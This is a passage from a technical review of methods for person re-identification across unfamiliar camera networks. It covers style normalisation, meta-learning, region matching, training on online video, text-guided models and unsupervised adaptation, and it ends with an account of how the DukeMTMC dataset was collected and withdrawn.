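With ordinary training, the learned mixture does worse on unseen datasets than a half-and-half split. Training adjusts ρ to work on the training cameras, which creates little pressure to remove their style. Choi and colleagues' solution, MetaBIN, changes how the network learns ρ and is one of the rehearsal methods described below.

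Jin and colleagues instead removed style from all channels and then put back the part that helps to identify people. Their module, SNR, takes a set of channels F, applies instance normalisation to get F̃, and calculates what was lost:

R = F − F̃

A small side network uses R to compute a weight a between 0 and 1 for each channel. The module outputs F⁺ = F̃ + aR, which restores the useful part of R. During training it also calculates F⁻ = F̃ + (1 − a)R, which contains the rest. Two extra losses compare triplets of images before and after restoration. Images of the same person should be closer together with F⁺ than with F̃, and images of different people should be farther apart. F⁻ should have the opposite effect.

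SNR reached 33.6% mAP from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC-reID, compared with 25.1% for instance normalisation alone in the same four places. It also raised mAP on Market-1501 to 84.7%, so it avoided the usual loss of accuracy on familiar cameras. Most of the improvement depended on the extra losses, since SNR scored only 26.1% on DukeMTMC-reID without them. A single SNR module helped more in the third or fourth stage than in the first or second, although Pan and colleagues had found that style differences lie mostly in early layers. This may be because SNR restores lost cues, which makes it safer to normalise later layers.

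SNR still learns only from the training cameras which cues identify people. Instance normalisation also can't correct for an unfamiliar viewpoint or a lamp that lights only half the scene, because neither scales and shifts all the values in a channel by the same amounts.

### Rehearsing a change of cameras

Meta-learning, in this context, means holding back some training datasets and treating them as if they came from a new network. MetaBIN repeats these steps throughout training:

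1. Draw images from all the training datasets and update every weight except ρ, using the identity and triplet losses.
2. Split the datasets at random into a practice group and a held-back group. With five datasets, three and two worked best.
3. Take a trial step using images from the practice group: ρ′ = ρ − η∇L_practice(ρ), where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size.
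4. Calculate the triplet loss on the held-back group with ρ′, and use it to update the original value: ρ ← ρ − κ∇L_held-back(ρ′), where κ is a second step size.

The trial step deliberately moves ρ too far. The practice loss includes one term that scatters each dataset's embeddings and another that mixes the datasets together, and both push ρ towards instance normalisation. The triplet loss pushes it back towards batch normalisation. The step size η varies between 0.001 and 0.1, so the held-back images test both mild and severe mistakes. By the end of training, most channels were still close to batch normalisation and only some had moved towards instance normalisation.

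These refinements matter less than the basic rehearsal. Choi and colleagues reached 69.4% mAP on the four small datasets with the identity loss in both steps and a fixed step size. The score rose to 70.8% when they switched to the triplet loss, 71.3% when they added the two special terms, and 72.3% when they also varied the step size.

Rehearsal improves accuracy much less when it updates the whole network. Choi and colleagues applied MLDG, an older method that does this, to the network with batch normalisation, and mAP rose only from 59.5% to 61.2%. *Learning to Generalize Unseen Domains* (2020) reports a similar result for ResNet-50 with an ordinary identity classifier. Meta-learning added 2.0 points of mAP on Market-1501 and nothing on CUHK03, in each case after training on three other datasets.

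That paper's own method, M3L, holds back one dataset at a time, updates a copy of the model on the others, then calculates the copy's loss on the held-back dataset. It also replaces the classifier with a memory of stored features, one entry per person, and compares each image with the entries. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that the classifier's weights tend to make this kind of training unstable.

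Rehearsal can only cover differences among the training datasets, of which there are usually three to five. The large ones come mostly from campuses. If a developer has only one dataset, Choi and colleagues suggest treating each camera as a separate domain. With this approach, MetaBIN scored 33.1% when trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, about the same as SNR.

A mixture of experts uses the differences between training datasets in another way. Instead of forcing one network to ignore them, the developer trains a separate network, or a small add-on to a shared one, for each dataset. A further component estimates how relevant each dataset is to a new image and combines the experts' embeddings:

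f(x) = w₁(x) f₁(x) + w₂(x) f₂(x) + … + w_K(x) f_K(x)

The weights add up to 1, so a dim indoor image might get 0.7 for an expert trained on indoor cameras and 0.3 for the others combined. *Generalizable Person Re-identification with Relevance-aware Mixture of Experts* (2021) introduced RaMoE, a method of this type.

*Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (Li, Gong and Zhang, 2026) lists results for both families when trained on three large datasets and tested on a fourth. RaMoE scores 56.5% mAP on Market-1501, compared with 48.1% for M3L, but only 13.5% on MSMT17, compared with 12.9%. SALDG, a mixture of experts from 2024, scores 57.6% on Market-1501 and 18.1% on MSMT17. A likely reason for the low MSMT17 scores is that a weighted average of experts helps only if at least one of them suits the new cameras. Running several experts also takes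 more computation than running one network.

### Comparing images region by region

An ordinary re-ID model compresses each image into one embedding before comparing it with other images. If the detector's crop leaves out someone's legs, or the person stands to one side of it, the whole embedding changes. *Interpretable and Generalizable Person Re-Identification with Query-Adaptive Convolution and Temporal Lifting* (Liao and Shao, 2019) avoids this with a method called QAConv, which keeps a grid of local features for each image and compares two grids directly.

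The network turns each image into a grid of 24 rows and 8 columns. Each of the 192 positions has a list of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. QAConv compares every position in the query with every position in the gallery image, which gives 36,864 cosine similarities. For each position i in the query, and each position j in the gallery image, it keeps only the best match:

m_i = max_j (q_i · g_j) and n_j = max_i (q_i · g_j)

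Query-adaptive convolution uses the query image's local features as a filter that slides over the gallery image, so a red bag near the left edge of one image can match the same bag near the middle of the other. A small final layer combines the 384 best-match scores into a single number, which a sigmoid function converts into an estimated probability that both images show the same person.

With a large ResNet-152 model trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, QAConv reached 33.6% mAP, compared with 18.4% for ordinary training with an identity loss. In the other direction, it reached 31.6%, compared with 21.4%. Liao and Shao also trained the ordinary model with a loss similar to QAConv's, and it scored about the same as with other losses, so the improvement came mainly from QAConv's matching. Users can also see which regions the system matched, although this doesn't prove that the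 match is right.

The main weakness is the storage and computing time required. A grid contains 24,576 numbers, 32 times as many as an embedding of 768. At four bytes per number, a gallery of a million images would take up about 98 gigabytes instead of three. Comparing the queries and gallery of DukeMTMC-reID took 26 seconds, or about 1.5 million pairs a second.

Training the original QAConv also took a lot of computation, because it stored a full grid for every person in the training set. Liao and Shao (2021), in *Graph Sampling Based Deep Metric Learning for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, removed this memory and changed how they built the batches. Before each pass through the data, their method takes one random image of each person and finds each person's nearest lookalikes. Each batch then contains one person and 31 lookalikes, with two images of each. These batches are much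 harder than random ones, so they also limit the size of each update to keep training stable. The changes cut training time on RandPerson from 25.4 hours to two and raised Rank-1 on CUHK03 by 6.8 points for a model trained on MSMT17.

In the 2019 paper, Liao and Shao also used the times of sightings. People who pass one camera together often pass the next one together, so their system looks for people filmed within 100 seconds of the person in the query. It finds their most likely matches on another camera and raises candidates who appear there at about the same time. The time score of a candidate X is

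p(X) = (1/|P|) Σ exp(−ΔT² / σ²)

where P is the set of likely matches for the companions, ΔT is the time between X and each of them, and σ sets how quickly the score falls. The system adds 0.2 to this score and multiplies the result by the score for appearance, so a person who walks alone can still match.

When QAConv was trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, re-ranking raised its mAP from 33.6% to 52.4%, and adding the time score raised it to 61.2%. Neither step requires training, but both use information from the new network's gallery, so the two higher results aren't comparable with those of models that score each pair of images on its own. The time score also needs accurate clocks and a query image from one of the network's cameras, so it can't help with a photograph from a missing child's parents until the system has found a first sighting.

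### Training on people from online video

Altering existing images is the easiest way to vary the training data, but it can make transfer worse. Many re-ID recipes erase random rectangles from training images to imitate people who are partly hidden. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021) found that this reduces accuracy on other datasets. Li and colleagues also found that random cropping and erasing lowered their method's mAP by about two points in cross-dataset tests. But Liao and Shao found that adding white squares at random positions helped QAConv, probably because the network had to match more than the most obvious region.

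Online video offers a wide variety of scenes. LUPerson-NL, the YouTube collection used to train DynaMix, has 10.7 million images from 21,697 scenes, compared with 15 cameras in MSMT17. Tracking software grouped the images into 433,997 presumed identities. Each person appears in only one video, so the data doesn't show how anyone looks on a second camera. Mamedov and colleagues say that simply adding such images to the training set makes re-ID worse, because they don't train the network to distinguish features of the person from features of the camera.

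ReMix, an earlier method, trains on labelled multi-camera images and single-camera images together. It draws the single-camera images at random and uses the tracking software's labels without correcting them. These pseudo-labels contain three kinds of error: some images show nobody clearly, some carry another person's label, and some people have several labels. DynaMix is designed to correct all three during training.

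DynaMix keeps two copies of its network. Training updates one directly, while the other follows slowly, taking 99.9% of its previous weights and 0.1% of the first copy's weights at each step. The slow copy is more stable, so DynaMix uses it to check the labels and, after training, to run searches. Training lasts 100 epochs of 400 batches each. Every epoch starts with these steps:

1. Choose four random images for each guessed identity and compute their embeddings with the slow copy.
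2. Compare each embedding with the centroids, which are the average embeddings of the guessed identities. Drop the image for this epoch if even the closest centroid has a similarity below 0.5. Give the image another identity's label if its similarity to that identity's centroid is above 0.6.
3. Link any two centroids with a similarity of at least 0.8, and treat each connected group as one person.
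4. Update each centroid to 30% of its old value plus 70% of the average of the new embeddings.

DynaMix then builds each batch as follows:

1. Choose eight people from the labelled data and average the embeddings of each one's images.
2. Pair each of them with a different person from the videos. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best overall one-to-one assignment, proposes the pairs, and DynaMix keeps those whose similarity is close to the median.
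3. Leave out people from the videos who have appeared in the last 30 epochs.
4. Take four images of each of the 16 people, using different cameras for those in the labelled data.

The losses pull images of the same person towards each other and towards that person's centroid, and push images of other people away. One loss also pulls together images of the same person from different cameras, and only the labelled data can provide such images.

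By the end of training, the relabelling had removed 7.4% of the images and 16% of the identities. Nobody knows how many of these corrections were right, because the collection has no true labels. The merging rule could make mistakes because if A resembles B and B resembles C, it joins all three even if A and C look quite different.

Mamedov and colleagues added the parts one at a time, starting from a version of ReMix that used the same YouTube images. They trained on all of MSMT17, including its test images, and tested on Market-1501:

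| Version | Rank-1 | mAP | Gain in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMix | 83.3% | 60.1% | – |
| + vision transformer | 84.5% | 63.9% | 3.8 |
| + efficient centroid updates | 84.9% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| + choice of pairs | 86.8% | 71.7% | 6.3 |
| + relabelling | 92.6% | 80.8% | 9.1 |

Relabelling contributes the most, at 9.1 of the 20.7 points. The designers added it last, and it depends on good centroids, so adding the parts in a different order might change how much each one contributes. They also tuned the settings on the same test.

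The 6.3-point gain from choosing pairs comes mostly from variety. In a separate comparison, random pairs scored 69.9% mAP, close to the 71.7% for pairs of medium similarity, while letting people from the videos reappear straight away lowered the score by nearly nine points. The most similar pairs did worst, at 64.9%, even though Liao and Shao had improved QAConv by filling each batch with lookalikes. Lookalikes probably helped QAConv because its training labels were reliable. In the YouTube data, two nearly identical "people" may be one person with two labels, and training the network to tell them apart teaches it a false distinction.

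The centroid updates matter more for speed than for accuracy. They take 15 minutes per epoch on two graphics cards, whereas embedding every image would take 90 minutes. Over 100 epochs, that is 25 hours instead of 150. DynaMix also trains on at most about an eighth of the YouTube images, because each batch has room for only 32 of them, or 1.28 million across all batches.

### Using text to train an image model

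CLIP, the general model behind CLIP-ReID, has an image network and a text network, trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Captions usually mention clothing and objects but not the colour cast of a lamp, so matching images to text might help a re-ID model ignore differences between cameras.

Re-ID datasets label images with identity numbers instead of captions, so CLIP-ReID learns a description of each person in the form "A photo of a [X]₁ [X]₂ [X]₃ [X]₄ person", where each [X] is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word. In the first stage of training, CLIP's image and text networks stay fixed and only these placeholders change, until each description matches images of the right person. In the second stage, the descriptions stay fixed and the image network learns to match them, alongside the usual re-ID losses. After training, the system needs only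 the image network.

Li and colleagues extended this in March 2026 with a method called MUVA. For the first stage they use the loss

L = −log [ exp(t_c · v_c) / Σ_j exp(t_c · v_j) ]

where t_c is the text embedding for person c and v_j is the average embedding of person j's images. The loss is small when a description fits its own person much better than anyone else. In the second stage, the text and image swap roles, so that each image should match its own person's description best.

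MUVA also learns separate descriptions of the head, upper body and legs. Li and colleagues found these regions in the training images using CogVLM, a vision-language model that can draw a box around whatever a user names. When a box was far too large or too small, they replaced it with a strip from the top, middle or bottom of the image. MUVA learns to predict the regions itself, so searches don't require CogVLM, which has 16.8 billion parameters to MUVA's 116 million.

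After training on three datasets, MUVA reaches 66.7% mAP on Market-1501, 48.6% on CUHK03 and 34.5% on MSMT17. Li and colleagues also tested how much the text contributed when they trained on one dataset. The scores are mAP:

| Version | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body, no text | 25.2% | 52.6% |
| Whole body, with text | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Body parts, no text | 26.7% | 56.8% |
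| Body parts, with text | 27.6% | 59.5% |

Adding text raises MUVA's score by 0.9 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other when the model also uses body parts. When it uses only the whole body, text raises the score by 0.8 points in one direction and lowers it by 0.7 in the other. The simplest version, with neither text nor body parts, beats PAT by seven points on MSMT17 and five on Market-1501. Much of MUVA's advantage therefore seems to come from starting with CLIP's image network.

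The placeholders in the learned descriptions also need not correspond to any words, so they could encode a typical background as easily as a red jacket. When Li and colleagues added real words about each dataset's lighting and resolution, mAP for transfer from MSMT17 to Market-1501 fell by a point.

*ALADIN* uses actual descriptions, in which a vision-language model, Qwen-VL, lists each person's top, bottom, shoes, carried items and accessories. A fixed copy of CLIP then links these words to regions of the image and guides a smaller re-ID network. For models trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, the paper's text reports a gain of four points of mAP, but the scores in its table show a gain of three. The method depends on accurate descriptions. In tests within Market-1501, making 20% of the attributes wrong lowered mAP from 89.4% to 88.0%, slightly below the 88.2% of a model trained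 without descriptions. Removing 80% of the attributes lowered mAP less.

Language models can also help re-rank the results of the first search. Ordinary re-ranking uses distances between the re-ID model's own embeddings, which are less reliable on unfamiliar cameras. *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes a vision-language model, fine-tuned on difficult pairs of re-ID images, that calculates a separate distance between the query and each candidate. Existing re-ranking methods can use this distance. The paper reports substantial gains in several cross-dataset tests. Running a large model on many pairs of images would be slow, so this method suits a shortlist better than a whole gallery.

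### Better networks or better data?

Jin and colleagues' results allow a fairly clean comparison of design and data, because they used the same ResNet-50 throughout. They trained it on Market-1501 alone or on four large datasets, with and without SNR. These are the mAP scores on the small datasets:

| Training | PRID | GRID | VIPeR | i-LIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 13.7% | 25.8% | 37.6% | 61.5% |
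| Market-1501, with SNR | 42.2% | 36.7% | 42.3% | 65.6% |
| Four datasets | 39.0% | 29.6% | 52.1% | 89.0% |
| Four datasets, with SNR | 60.0% | 41.3% | 65.0% | 91.9% |

SNR improves results on PRID and GRID more than training on three extra datasets does, while the extra datasets help more on VIPeR and i-LIDS. Using both gives the best result on all four. Jin and colleagues think PRID and GRID differ most from the training data in style, which would explain why removing style helps most there.

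Recent methods are harder to compare because they differ in design and in the extra images they train on, either before or alongside the labelled dataset. The mAP scores below come from Li and colleagues and from Mamedov and colleagues.

| Method | Other training images | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBIN | ImageNet (general photographs) | 10.4% | 39.9% |
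| PAT | ImageNet | 18.2% | 47.3% |
| TransMatcher | ImageNet | 18.4% | 52.0% |
| ReMix | People from online video | – | 52.4% |
| MUVA | Captioned images, through CLIP | 27.6% | 59.5% |
| DynaMix | People from online video | 36.7% | 77.7% |

The two best methods both used a great deal of outside data, but extra images alone do not guarantee better results. ReMix also had extra images, yet it only matches TransMatcher, which compares local features much as QAConv does and used no online video. When the labelled dataset is RandPerson, ReMix does worse than TransMatcher, scoring 45.4% on Market-1501 compared with 49.1%.

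Mamedov and colleagues conclude that DynaMix's lead over PAT and TransMatcher comes from training on mixed data, not from a stronger network. Their ablation partly supports this, since the vision transformer accounts for only 3.8 of the 20.7 points. A smaller transformer trained on all of MSMT17 also reached 72.7% on Market-1501, 14 points more than TransMatcher. But network size matters too, because the larger network added another eight points.

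The ablation can't show how much the YouTube images themselves contribute, because even its first row includes them. DynaMix's network had also learned from another collection of people in online videos before the main training. Mamedov and colleagues say that only ReMix and DynaMix use additional single-camera data, but their table also includes ISR, which learned from outside videos.

DynaMix's lead most likely comes from combining varied images with corrected labels. Researchers could test this by training the same pre-trained transformer on the labelled data alone, and by training TransMatcher or MUVA on the YouTube images with DynaMix's corrected labels.

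## What is gained by adapting a model to the new network?

Domain adaptation trains a model further on images from the network where it will be used, usually without identity labels. It still gives better results than the best methods that don't use such images, but by a smaller margin than before. It also requires the operator to collect and group images of everyone who passes, before there is anyone to search for.

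### Treating clusters as people

Most methods start with a model trained on labelled images from elsewhere, then repeat these steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every image from the new network.
2. Measure the distances between the embeddings and group nearby images into clusters.
3. Treat each cluster as one person, and use its number as a pseudo-label for its images.
4. Train the model on these labels with the identity and triplet losses.
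5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

The usual clustering program, DBSCAN, finds crowded regions. It starts a cluster from an image with enough neighbours within a set distance, adds those neighbours, then adds the neighbours of any that also have enough. It does not require the number of people in advance. Methods differ in how they treat outliers, the images outside any crowded region. *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* leaves them out until the next round, while *Joint Noise-Tolerant Learning and Meta Camera Shift Adaptation for Unsupervised Person Re-Identification* (2021) gives them labels based on their nearest neighbours.

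The 2021 paper also measures distance by how many neighbours two images share. In its simplest form, this is

d(i, j) = 1 − |R(i) ∩ R(j)| / |R(i) ∪ R(j)|

where R(i) is the set of images that are among the nearest neighbours of image i and also have i among theirs. The distance is 0 if two images have all these neighbours in common and 1 if they have none.

Training pulls together all images with the same label, so if clustering wrongly merges two people, training can reinforce the mistake. In an invented example, each embedding is a single number, the program links images that are no more than 1.0 apart, and retraining moves each image halfway towards the centre of its cluster.

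| | Ana, image 1 | Ana, image 2 | Ben, image 1 | Ben, image 2 | Smallest gap between Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| After training as one person | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| After training as two people | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.3 |

Ana's second image is 0.8 from Ben's first, so the program puts all four images in one cluster. Training then halves that distance, so even a limit of 0.5 would merge the two people in the next round. With correct labels, the same amount of training would have moved their images far enough apart to stay separate.

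The opposite mistake is to split one person's images into several clusters, often because of camera bias. If Ana's images from two cameras get different labels, training pushes those images apart and makes the bias worse.

### Deciding which labels to trust

The confidence-guided paper, from October 2026, describes a method called CGPLR that tries to stop these errors from spreading. After each clustering, it gives every label a confidence score:

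w = 0.25c + 0.25s + 0.3m + 0.2t

Here c measures how close the image is to the centre of its cluster, and s is the share of the image's five nearest neighbours that are in the same cluster. The margin m is 0.5 if another cluster's centre is equally close, and rises towards 1 as that centre gets farther away. The last term, t, is the share of the previous three rounds in which the image was in the same cluster.

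CGPLR keeps the highest-confidence labels in each cluster. It moves an image with middling confidence to another cluster only if the evidence for that cluster is clearly stronger and at least three of the five neighbours belong to it. The remaining images get no identity label in that round, and the model learns from them only by giving similar embeddings to lightly and heavily altered copies of each one.

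The table shows Rank-1, then mAP, in per cent. All three versions use a ResNet-50.

| Version | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 | Market-1501 to CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.6 / 15.4 | 72.8 / 48.9 | 37.2 / 23.1 |
| Plain clustering | 64.8 / 35.2 | 89.6 / 76.4 | 60.9 / 35.6 |
| CGPLR | 76.4 / 47.6 | 95.1 / 87.7 | 67.3 / 40.7 |

Plain clustering provides most of the improvement on all three transfers. CGPLR beats ADDNet, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, by only about one point. On one graphics card, adapting to Market-1501 takes six hours with CGPLR and just under five with plain clustering, and searches are equally fast afterwards.

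Leaving doubtful images unlabelled seems to matter. Forcing the method to choose a cluster for these images lowered mAP on MSMT17 by 3.5 points, more than any other change the researchers tested. After adaptation to Market-1501, 89.4% of the labels from plain clustering matched the true identities, compared with 97.8% of the labels CGPLR kept unchanged.

However, the published rule does not fit these results. The rule keeps a label only if the label's confidence is above the cluster's median by a set amount, so it should keep at most half of the labels in a cluster, but the paper reports keeping 79%. The code is public, so other researchers can check whether the rule or the figure is wrong.

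### Intermediate domains and missing training data

*AIDA-ReID*, published in May 2026 by largely the same researchers, trains on intermediate domains, which are artificial mixtures of the styles of several datasets. The aim is to prepare the model for conditions that lie between the datasets it knows. The method takes the values in one channel of the network, removes the image's own mean and spread, as instance normalisation does, and substitutes a blend from several datasets:

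x̃ = Σ α_k [σ_k (x − μ) / σ + μ_k]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the original image, μ_k and σ_k are those for an image from dataset k, and the weights α_k add up to 1. If the blended mean is 10 and the blended standard deviation is 2, the values (2, 4, 6) become (7.6, 10, 12.4). A further loss penalises any difference between the embeddings before and after the change.

A controller is supposed to adjust the weights when training becomes uncertain or unstable. In the published formula, it subtracts the same amount from every weight and then restores their total to 1. The weights start out equal, so this never changes them. The paper reports a further gain from the controller, but its table shows lower mAP with the controller on all three test datasets, including a fall from 41.3% to 39.9% on MSMT17.

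*AIDA-ReID* also tests source-free adaptation, which uses the trained model and unlabelled images from the new network but not the original training images. This would let a supplier deliver a model without sharing the photographs it was trained on. The method reaches 86.4% mAP on Market-1501 and 59.5% on MSMT17. But the model was first trained with labels on Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID and MSMT17, then adapted to those same datasets, so these scores don't show how well it would adapt to a new network.

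The CGPLR paper lists SecureDA, a 2025 method that adapts a model without its original training data, at 36.7% mAP from Market-1501 to MSMT17. That is ten points below ADDNet, which does use the original data. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the missing data may not explain the whole gap.

### Updating the model as footage arrives

The methods so far need a large collection of images from the new network before training starts. In *Online Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Person Re-identification*, Rami, Ospici and Lathuilière (2022) proposed a setting in which images arrive as a stream and the operator may keep them only for a limited time.

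The main difficulty is that a model trained only on the latest people can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Rami, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Guided Similarity Preservation for Online Person Re-Identification*, tested this by splitting the people in the target training set into five groups and discarding each group's images after use. In one test, mAP on CUHK03 fell from 20.5% after the second group to 13.5% after the third.

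Their remedy, S2P, uses images from the original labelled dataset as substitutes for the discarded ones. For each new image, it finds the most similar labelled image and keeps all the pictures of that person. Later training must preserve the similarities between these substitutes, as measured by a slowly changing copy of the model. The table shows mAP for SpCL, a 2020 clustering method, with and without S2P. The first row comes from the CGPLR paper.

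| Images from the new network | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| All available throughout | 26.8% | 76.7% |
| Discarded after each group | 14.7% | 53.5% |
| Discarded after each group, with S2P | 20.2% | 69.1% |

SpCL loses 12 points in one direction and 23 in the other when images are discarded, and S2P recovers about half to two-thirds of that. S2P still trains on each group's images 20 times before discarding them, so the operator has to store them for a while. *Lifelong Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Person Re-identification with Coordinated Anti-forgetting and Adaptation* (2021) instead keeps some past images in a memory for reuse.

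Test-time adaptation makes smaller changes while the system is answering queries. *Test-time Similarity Modification for Person Re-identification toward Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) introduced TEMP, which updates the model on each small batch of images and can then discard them. Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *DART³*, start from the camera-by-camera normalisation described earlier, but treat the averages for the query images as adjustable. They found that errors become more common as the distance between a query and its nearest gallery images grows, so their method tries to reduce that distance:

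L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ)

B is the number of queries in the batch, j runs over the three gallery images nearest to query i, and k runs over the whole gallery. dᵢⱼ is the distance between query i and gallery image j, and τ controls how sharply the method favours close images. The loss falls when a query moves closer to its three nearest images relative to the rest, even if those three images show a different person.

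DART³ raises CLIP-ReID's mAP from 50.3% to 56.7% when the model is trained on MSMT17 and tested on Market-1501, and from 23.2% to 25.7% in the other direction. TEMP adds at most 0.3 points on these transfers. DART³ also helps when an operator adds cameras to an existing network. After training on five MSMT17 cameras, CLIP-ReID scored 42.1% on the other ten without adaptation and 46.0% with DART³. DART³ does not help on cameras the model was trained on.

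DART³ may be no better than plain normalisation. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that TransReID, when moved from MSMT17 to Market-1501, scores 44.8% with normalisation and up to 51.6% with DART³. Song and colleagues had reported 52.5% with normalisation alone, from almost the same starting score. Bhattacharya and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the best settings for a new network requires a validation set.

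### Does adaptation still pay?

The next table compares adapted models with DynaMix, which has the best scores among models that use no target images. Each cell gives Rank-1, then mAP, in per cent.

| Method | Target images | Network | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 | Market-1501 to CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMix | None | Vision transformer | 65.5 / 36.7 | 91.1 / 77.7 | 51.0 / 52.2 |
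| CGPLR | Unlabelled | ResNet-50 | 76.4 / 47.6 | 95.1 / 87.7 | 67.3 / 40.7 |
| *AIDA-ReID* | Unlabelled | ResNet-50 | 72.1 / 58.9 | 96.8 / 89.6 | – |

CGPLR's mAP is about 11 points higher than DynaMix's on MSMT17 and 10 points higher on Market-1501. The best methods published in 2021 beat TransMatcher, which used no target images, by about 15 points on MSMT17 and 28 on Market-1501. Plain clustering with a ResNet-50 now does slightly worse than DynaMix on both datasets.

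The CUHK03 result is unclear because CGPLR leads by 16 points on Rank-1 but trails by 11 on mAP. Most other models have similar Rank-1 and mAP scores on this dataset, so the two papers may have used different versions of the test.

The 58.9% mAP that *AIDA-ReID* reports on MSMT17 also needs confirmation. It is 11 points above CGPLR's mAP, even though AIDA-ReID's Rank-1 is lower, and it exceeds the 52.0% that PAT reached after training on MSMT17 with labels. The CGPLR paper comes from much the same group but omits this result from its comparison.

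The comparison is uneven because DynaMix has a stronger network and trained on more than ten million additional images, while CGPLR started from a ResNet-50 that had learned only from general photographs and one labelled re-ID dataset. Adaptation raised that ResNet-50's mAP on MSMT17 by 32 points. None of these papers adapts DynaMix, but it could improve, since it reaches 76.3% on MSMT17 when trained there with labels. Adapting it would probably give a better result than either approach alone.

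An operator can also train on more than one labelled dataset. Mamedov and colleagues trained on three, without any images from the target dataset, and came within about four points of CGPLR's mAP on both MSMT17 and Market-1501.

Adaptation may also help less on a working network than in these tests. The target images are unlabeled, but researchers selected them for a re-ID dataset, so most people in them appear on several cameras. At the Cleveland airport, only one person in seven did. *Real-Time Online Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Real-World Person Re-identification* (2023) makes a similar point and requires the system to produce its own crops from the video stream. Lee and colleagues add that adapted models often overfit to the target network, so a company with cameras at ten sites might need to adapt the model ten times.

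Adaptation is still worthwhile when accuracy at one site matters most and the operator can collect suitable images. For a quick installation, or for many sites at once, a model like DynaMix now loses much less accuracy without adaptation than earlier models did.

### Collecting images of everyone first

Adapting a model to MSMT17 uses 32,621 images of 1,041 people. A station operator would have to collect equivalent images of passengers who are neither missing nor suspected of anything before the adapted model could run its first search.

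Clustering then groups the images by person across all the cameras. Combined with the time and place of each image, a cluster is a record of where someone went. An ordinary re-ID system also computes embeddings for everyone, but it needs to search for a person's other sightings only when staff submit a query. Adaptation links everyone's sightings, and CGPLR does this in each of its 50 rounds. These records become more accurate as the method improves.

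Source-free adaptation does not avoid this, because it still needs images of passers-by, even though it does not need the original training images. Online adaptation lets the operator delete the images of passers-by sooner, but with the loss of accuracy described above. The model still keeps what it learned from the images after they are deleted.

Camera-by-camera normalisation needs only a few dozen images from each camera and does not group them by person, so an operator could try it before deciding whether full adaptation is worth the extra data collection.

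## Whose images are the models built on, and who does the research?

Re-ID models learn from pictures of people. Even when a model is trained on synthetic characters, researchers usually test it on pictures of real people. DukeMTMC, the video collection behind the DukeMTMC-reID dataset, has an unusually clear public record of how researchers obtained its pictures. Duke University withdrew the collection in 2019 because the filming had broken the terms of its ethics approval, but researchers still train and test on the images.

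### Filming outside the chapel

In March 2014, computer scientists at Duke University in North Carolina set up eight cameras around the university chapel and recorded people walking between classes. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), each camera recorded 85 minutes of video on one day, and the footage shows about 2,000 people in more than 2 million frames. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) gives the likely date as 14 March, based on the video's time stamps and the weather. The footage also shows people going into the chapel to worship.

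The researchers filmed between lectures because they wanted a crowd. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) explains that they also wanted ordinary obstacles to tracking, such as umbrellas, bicycles and people who linger out of camera view.

Institutional review boards at American universities review research on human subjects. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the newspaper that Duke's board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data with other researchers only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

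The researchers did put up posters at every entrance to the area. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, described them in a letter to the editor of The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that the posters explained the research and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their images erased, and that nobody got in touch. He did not mention consent forms.

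The lack of requests is weak evidence that 2,000 people agreed. To object, they would have had to notice a poster on a gloomy day, read it on the way to class and then make a request. The newspaper could not obtain a picture of the poster, so it is unclear whether it warned that strangers could download the video.

In September 2016, the Duke team and colleagues in Italy published the data to help researchers compare systems that track many people across several cameras. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation had funded the work. Another group then created DukeMTMC-reID by cropping the people out of the footage, using the team's labels and boxes. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, think software could do this cropping automatically, so it would have cost far less than filming and labelling people from scratch.

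Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced who was using the data through published papers. Of the citations they could verify, 143 (47.8%) came from China and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime. According to the Duke Chronicle, a New York Times article about the tracking of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, had named all four as suppliers of face recognition software to Chinese police. One of the Megvii papers on Harvey's list is *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering*, the source of the earlier example of joining tracks from different cameras. Harvey also found papers with links to the US Department of Homeland Security, IARPA, IBM and Microsoft.

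These papers show that the organisations carried out or supported research with the Duke images, but not that the images helped to build any particular police system. Schoenfeld said the university had no way of knowing how people had used the data they downloaded.

### Withdrawal and apology

In 2019, Harvey and LaPlace published their findings, and the Financial Times reported on the Duke data and a Microsoft collection of more than 10 million face images. The press reports led Duke's review board to investigate, and the university took the website down on 25 April 2019.

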